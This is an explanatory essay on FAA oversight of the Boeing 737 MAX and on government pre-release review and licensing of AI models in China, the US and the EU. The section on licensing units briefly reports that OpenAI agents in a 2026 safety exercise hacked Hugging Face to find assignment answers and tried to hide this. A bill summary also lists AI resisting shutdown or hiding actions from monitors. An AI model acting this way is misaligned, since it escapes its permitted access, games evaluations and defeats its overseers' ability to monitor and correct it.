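Boeing did not update its safety analysis after it strengthened MCAS, because it considered high-speed flight the critical case.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, if the company called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

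In March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of the software from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. It also found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result, but found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing said no rule required it to share the documents containing the result.

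The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread its description over several documents. Many were revisions of papers for the previous 737, and some still described only the high-speed version of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists with a complete description would probably have demanded a closer study, and that their involvement would probably have made the design safer.

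In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022, and a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had cut the power.

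The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a stabiliser that moves by itself, but the order did not mention MCAS.

The following month, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years, or one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and expected the new instructions to keep the risk low in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

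### Capture or lack of knowledge

The Democratic staff who wrote the House committee's report blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave this idea its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek out regulation because governments can subsidise them, keep out their rivals and hold up their prices. They usually get their way because a few firms with a lot to gain organise more easily than a public whose members each lose a little. If a rule costs 300 million people a dollar each and gives ten firms $30 million each, the firms will lobby for it and hardly anyone else will notice. One of Stigler's examples was the federal board that controlled airline routes, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

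Boeing mainly wanted less scrutiny, so Stigler's account of firms using regulation against their rivals fits only loosely. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, also covers capture that weakens regulation. Carpenter and Moss complain that writers allege capture too readily. They ask for evidence of what the public interest required, of a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry's interest, and of deliberate efforts by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. A decision that suits a company is not enough, because an agency can also make such a decision by mistake.

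Some of the FAA's record meets this test fairly well. On the Boeing 787, FAA managers overruled their own specialists on lightning protection and sided with the company. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, a law that the industry had lobbied for directed the FAA to delegate more fully to companies such as Boeing.

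Capture explains the approval of MCAS itself less well. Boeing's plan to play down the software makes sense only if the company expected the FAA to ask for more once it understood what MCAS did, and a company has little need to mislead an agency that already serves its interests. The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, supports the simpler explanation that the FAA lacked knowledge. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the audit found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

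Cases in which the FAA's specialists understood the danger help separate the explanations. More engineers and better information would have helped with MCAS before the first crash, but not with the 787, where managers ignored the specialists they had. The decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash is harder to classify, because the FAA knew about the danger by then but may honestly have trusted its instructions to pilots. The two problems can also reinforce each other, since delegating more work to a company leaves the agency with fewer people who know enough to challenge it.

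### The case for delegation

Flying on a certified airliner is among the safest ways to travel. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but a flaw in the airliner's certified design did not cause it. The MAX had two fatal crashes in somewhat more than half a million flights before its grounding, roughly ten times the world average rate, though two crashes are a small sample.

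This record is good evidence that delegation can work, because most of the world's aviation authorities delegate. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Even if these numbers are only roughly right, the FAA could not repeat Boeing's work without becoming many times larger or taking far longer on each aircraft.

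Manufacturers also have strong reasons of their own to avoid crashes. The MAX crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, about 50 times the maximum of $400 million it could have owed Southwest. Risking that loss to avoid the payment would have been a bad bet if the chance of disaster exceeded 2%. Boeing's managers presumably thought the chance was much smaller, and an authority that relies on a company's judgement will share its mistakes.

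### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers at the agency, and companies face penalties for interfering with these employees' work. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical new design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave. In a statement by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chairman, Peter DeFazio, promised to push the agency to carry out the Act "without delay".

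The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. Congress exempted both versions that month, in return for other safety improvements to the MAX fleet.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with a revised MCAS that compares both sensors and with simulator training for pilots. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors then issued the certificate for each new aircraft themselves.

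On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held it and never refitted them. The FAA had issued that aircraft's certificate itself, so taking this power away from Boeing had not prevented the fault. An inspector who sees a finished aircraft cannot easily check bolts behind a wall panel. The following month, an expert panel set up under the 2020 Act reported that Boeing's employees still had reason to fear retaliation for raising safety concerns.

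In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. From September 2025 Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing all of them for the MAX and the 787. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen comparable results whether Boeing or the agency signed the certificates, and that its inspectors would now spend more time on risks earlier in production, where they might have noticed the missing bolts.

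The comparison is reassuring about common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. Boeing was building around 50 of these aircraft a month, so each side probably certified about 200. If one aircraft in 1,000 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts, a group of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing none. The decision applies only to finished aircraft, and the FAA still has to approve the designs of new models.

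## Government checks on AI models before release, in China and the United States

China's internet regulator checks many AI services before companies may open them to the public. The United States has no law requiring such checks, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls that led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a new model to a few partners at the government's request. The administration denies that companies need its permission to release a model.

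### China's filing rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, which took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means that it could influence what people think or help them organise. A draft from April 2023 would have applied this requirement to every generative AI service offered to the public. The final wording is narrower, but in practice it covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

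The procedure has four steps:

1. The company tests its service against a technical standard, or hires a testing firm to do so.
2. It sends the results to the cyberspace office of its province, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. Provincial officials examine the file, try out the service and may ask for changes.
4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the case and, if it is satisfied, adds the service to a public list.

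Chinese law calls this a filing, but it works as prior approval because a company must do more than inform the authority: it must wait for an answer before opening its service. Baidu, for example, limited its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval.

The CAC had admitted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by the start of November 2025, so the pace rose from about 19 a month to about 31. An app that only connects to a model already on the list can register with the provincial office through a lighter procedure, and 306 had done so by November 2025. The CAC does not publish the names of services it rejects, so outsiders cannot work out how often it refuses.

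### What Chinese officials test

The technical standard, which a government committee published in February 2024, lists 31 risks. The first group consists of content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, damage to the country's image and threats to national unity. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 largely follows this one.

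| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so the chatbot has to discuss politics in an acceptable way.

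Chinese officials also put their own questions to the models. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others, often on politically sensitive subjects and on President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed at first without learning exactly why, and that the process took months.

These pass marks suit a government that wants to control what a chatbot usually tells people. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That allowance would make no sense for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because one useful answer could be enough. Under the 2024 standard, providers should also pay attention to longer-term dangers, including malware and biological weapons, but the standard includes no test for them.

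### What the Chinese rule leaves out

The measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any ability and use it internally without a filing. It also needs no filing if it serves only foreign customers, or if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for people abroad to download and run.

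China's rule delays a company when it opens a service to the Chinese public, after most of the research is done. This may be one reason why the rule has not kept Chinese developers far behind. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

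### The American executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were considering a process for such models. As he described it, this would have been prior approval, with models "released to the wild after they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

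According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, President Trump rejected a draft order with a 90-day review because he worried that it would stifle innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed the final order on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing the signing ceremony for a similar order.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which of them count as "covered", using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. A developer may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer may also work with officials to select "trusted partners", who get the model early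 to protect important systems.

The order adds that nothing in this part of it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from citing this part of the order as their authority for licensing, but another clause preserves every power that departments already have under other laws. A further clause prevents companies from enforcing any of the order in court. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took the licensing clause to mean that the order expressly forbids a new licensing regime, which is a stronger claim than the wording supports.

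The 30 days cover only the time before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one, so the total delay could be much longer than a month.

On paper, the order is a voluntary version of a notification rule. Unlike a full approval law, it has no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release and no penalty. It does have a scope clause, but the clause is secret. The Brennan Center asked who would have the final say if the government's testers and the developer disagreed, and the order does not settle this.

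### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had just released Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

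The government used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled.

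According to Mayer Brown's summary of press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and reach its full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, which had found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them too, and that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

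Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government had not published its letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders could not check either side's account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications, but the law did not require their consent for a letter of this kind.

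On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

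### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group, which numbered 20 according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack.

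OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company accepted the delay because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury secretary.

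The White House rejected this description. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI had spoken of receiving a green light.

### A framework that the public cannot read

At the start of August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and an official confirmed this to CBS News without describing its contents. Under the order, the test of hacking ability is classified but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

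Public information about the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about a briefing for companies on 4 August. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. One of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mix of officials will review it for up to 30 days. During that time, even the developer's staff may have only limited access to it.

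The voluntary American review appears to exempt open-weight models. That is odd if the aim is security, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The exemption also seems to cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials. This probably makes little difference, because a voluntary review could hardly have reached their developers anyway, but exempting American open-weight models could matter more.

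Nolan also reports that smaller companies dislike the arrangement, although it spares many of them a review. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework, so the largest developers had a better chance than others to influence it.

### The September accord and its deadlines

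On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026), *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

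Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates for safety measures, according to the White House summary quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should have announced how it will put controls in place, including controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

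These deadlines require the companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. According to *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, the companies also stressed the need to develop standards for the audits themselves, and they will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, much as food companies choose the experts who judge their ingredients. The published deadlines do not make a model's release depend on the auditor's findings.

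### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step did. Its reason is that officials decided what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. It sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's agreement two weeks later as voluntary in name only.

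Critics on the right have reached much the same conclusion, including Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer told Nolan's readers to expect a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, which has long attacked the FDA for blocking useful drugs, argues that the present arrangement may be even worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA works under a law that Congress wrote, has to give technical reasons and lets companies appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside the talks knows why its models were judged too dangerous or why they were later judged safe enough.

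The administration replies that the order created no licensing requirement, that testing is voluntary and that companies decide on their own releases. This is correct as a statement of the general law. OpenAI would have committed no offence if it had ignored the White House and released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

But the reply does not fit Anthropic, which did need a licence, by name, for every foreign user of Fable and Mythos. The terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls also look much like a licence, since they impose conditions and he can withdraw his consent. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

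A rough calculation shows how such a threat can work without any general rule. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and Fable was unavailable for 19. If a day of delay and a day of shutdown cost a company the same, it should wait for clearance only if it thinks releasing without clearance carries more than a 68% chance of a shutdown. But a shutdown also cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work. If each day of shutdown costs three times as much as a day of delay, waiting is better whenever that chance is above 23%. After the letter to Anthropic, a cautious company could easily have put the chance that high.

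Anthropic says it worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and it received the letter anyway. This weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a company that takes part in voluntary testing cannot count on being left alone afterwards. A formal approval would normally offer more protection, since an authority usually has to give reasons for withdrawing one.

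For those few weeks, the government ran something close to a prior approval system for two companies. It had a real sanction but had published no standard, and the companies could appeal only by suing. It is less clear whether this has become a lasting system, because two cases in one month are little evidence and the framework that would settle the question is secret.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Next Web calls the framework a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. A classified test has one advantage, since developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. That justifies hiding the questions, but not the rules on who must submit a model or what happens if it fails.

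Without published rules it is also hard to tell a security decision from a favour or a punishment. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, and the think tank sees that dispute as a reason to distrust the process, though it thinks the controls may have been legitimate. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone.

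Anthropic and both think tanks want Congress to set up a formal process, though they would give it different powers. Several bills would set one up.

### How much the government can check

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly has a budget of $15 million. The FDA charges more than that in fees to review four new drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might bill more than three times as much to certify one reactor design. If an employee costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the budget pays for about 50 people.

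If six companies each submitted four models a year and every review took the full 30 days, about two reviews would be under way at any time. Each would have about 25 people if the staff did nothing else. That is enough to run a set of tests, but probably not enough to question a large company's evidence thoroughly. The NSA has far more money and people, so the government's total capacity is greater than this, though outsiders can't say by how much.

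Skilled testers are harder for the centre to find than computing power. OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. At about $1.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $1 million, or 7% of the centre's budget. But the centre relied partly on OpenAI's own experts to explain the model, as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's engineers.

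The June order also limits the test to a model's ability to attack computers. An article published by Tech Policy Press argues that examination by the NSA does not amount to a safety review. The agency may learn what the model can do while the public learns nothing. A government can have good reasons to want early access for its own defence, but that access does not show that the model is safe for everyone else.

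### The European Union's different approach

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies mainly on duties and penalties, and a company may release a general-purpose model without prior approval. If training the model took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes it poses a systemic risk. The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model. The Act comes closest to requiring prior approval for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or border control, which must be assessed before sale. Most makers may do the assessment themselves, but some, such as certain makers of systems that identify people by their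 faces or fingerprints, need an outside body to do it.

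## Proposals to license AI by law

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed in his 2017 law review article "An FDA for Algorithms" a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. The subcommittee's two leaders proposed a licensing system that September. By May 2025 Altman had turned against the idea, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

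### What a licence would cover

The FDA approves a particular drug for a particular use. AI has no equally obvious unit, and a legislature could attach a licence to any of five things:

- The developer. A company would have to show that it has competent staff, good security and sound procedures. The authority would have few decisions to make, but a careful company can still build a dangerous model.
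- The training run. The authority would decide before the model existed, which is the only way to stop a company from creating it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist, so the decision would rest on plans and predictions.
- The model. This is closest to drug approval, because the authority could examine test results for a finished product. However, the developer and its customers can go on changing the model afterwards.
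- The deployment. A company can offer a model through its own website, where it can filter requests and cut off users, or publish the weights for anyone to download. An authority could allow the website and refuse the download.
- The use. An authority could license AI for diagnosing patients, say, or for running a power grid. The risks are easier to define there, but people who want to misuse a general-purpose model will not apply.

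Licensing only deployment would leave out whatever a company does with a model in-house, such as the safety exercise that OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they also tried to hide what they were doing.

### Computing power as the trigger

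Most proposals decide which models to cover by the number of calculations used to train them. A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, and cannot change it by describing the product differently. Large training runs are also hard to hide. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that companies that supply computing power may be able to detect a run that its developer has not reported.

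The usual thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 calculations. A high-end chip of 2023 can do about 10^15 a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 calculations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which few organisations can afford.

The number of calculations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs C calculations today will need

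C × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. A model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and 1.6 × 10^24 in four. It would drop below a threshold of 10^25 after about 27 months. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range for the halving time of 5 to 14 months, so two years of progress could cut the requirement by anything from 3 to 28 times.

Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply, by training it further or giving it better tools, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Lawmakers then have to decide whether to count the large model's training as well.

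The leading companies keep using more computing power, so their newest models will probably stay above a fixed threshold. The models that fall below it will be cheaper ones with abilities that the leading models had a year or two earlier. That matters little if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, but a great deal if the danger is, for example, a fixed amount of help with making a biological weapon.

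A legislature can let officials adjust the threshold, but then officials decide how far the law extends. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let an official raise its threshold but never lower it. The official would have to consider improvements in training methods, even though these are normally a reason to lower the threshold. The ban on lowering it would protect small companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach.

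### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's reputation, and his Harvard colleague Carson Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto over what the company does next.

Each power makes the other more effective. A company tests more because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. It also has reason to keep the regulator's trust, since its future profits depend on products that still need approval. Most of the cost comes from the experiments done before the decision.

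The system works for medicines partly because of conditions that have little to do with the FDA itself. Carpenter and Ezell identify six and ask how far each holds for frontier AI.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A molecule that the law defines | Many people can alter a model, and it is unclear when it becomes a new one |
| It can identify the companies | Patents and high costs make them well known | The main developers are known, but cheaper training could add many more |
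| Tests can measure the risks | Known harms, in large samples of patients | No well-established signs of catastrophic risk |
| It can see that companies have run the tests | Companies register drugs before trials, and outside scientists take part | Companies test in private and document it inconsistently |
| It can see new products being developed | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Large training runs are visible, but small changes may not be |
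| Industry and professions support the rules | Few companies per disease, and doctors who control use | Comparable institutions are only starting to form |

The difficulty of identifying the product also makes it harder to collect evidence about safety. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If every customer has altered a model slightly, a regulator cannot easily tell whether an accident with one version suggests that the others are dangerous too. Companies that adapt models may also know too little to test them properly, because the original developer keeps much of the information to itself.

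Another difference is that a drug that never reaches the market is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a thief can copy an unreleased AI model's weights and use them. A regulator may therefore have to control the development of AI models as well as their sale.

Carpenter and Ezell are most worried about testing. Drug regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. An AI regulator may be able to list possible harms but not estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses tend to try what people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to regulators whose stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, or may behave better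 in tests than in use.

They argue that a frightening scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule, and that people would respond to a disaster as it unfolded.

Even an established regulator struggles to make companies finish their tests. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and there is no comparable workforce for AI.

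A country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients, but a dangerous AI model developed under lax rules could cause damage anywhere. A country that requires approval for AI would therefore need other countries to adopt similar minimum rules.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are permanent. Approval of medicines took most of a century to develop, starting with the 1906 law, which required no approval. They suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reports of accidents, could teach regulators what to measure before anyone gives them a veto. They also doubt that countries always compete to have the weakest rules, because European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American approach. The plan's main weakness, as they admit, is that a first disaster could be too severe to recover from, which would be a reason to start with strict rules.

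Some conditions for licensing AI look better now than in 2024. A handful of companies develop the most capable American models, and they have accepted outside auditors in principle. Testing remains the largest gap, because an authority that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will make many wrong decisions. A veto would mainly let it choose between approving too many dangerous models and refusing too many safe ones.

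### The bills of 2026

The proposals before Congress differ most in what happens to a new model if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | What it covers | May a new model go out if the government does nothing? | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | No | 20 years in prison, or closure of the company |
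| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems whose training used over $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them | Yes | $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Yes | $10 million per violation per day, or 10 years in prison |
| Anthropic's framework | Models above 10^25 calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Apparently yes, after independent tests | Government can block or reverse a release |

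The strictest bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary does not make clear whether every model would then need its own approval. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

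The ban depends on a very broad definition. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A court could decide that models on sale in 2026 already meet this test. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. The ban is fairly narrow if a system has to meet all of these criteria, but wide if one is enough, since OpenAI's agents met the second when they got into Hugging Face. Like Britain's ban on psychoactive drugs, the ban offers no route to approval for anything inside the definition.

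Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes almost the opposite approach. A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop its system, cut off users and shut it down, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred. Incidents include a system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

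A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied, although the company could still go to court.

The bill fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. It covers harm "unintended by a developer or operator", and courts could disagree about whether that includes an attack that the person running the system intended but the developer did not. The definition of a covered company also assumes that it offers the system as a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only published a model's weights might not be covered, and in any case could not shut down other people's copies.

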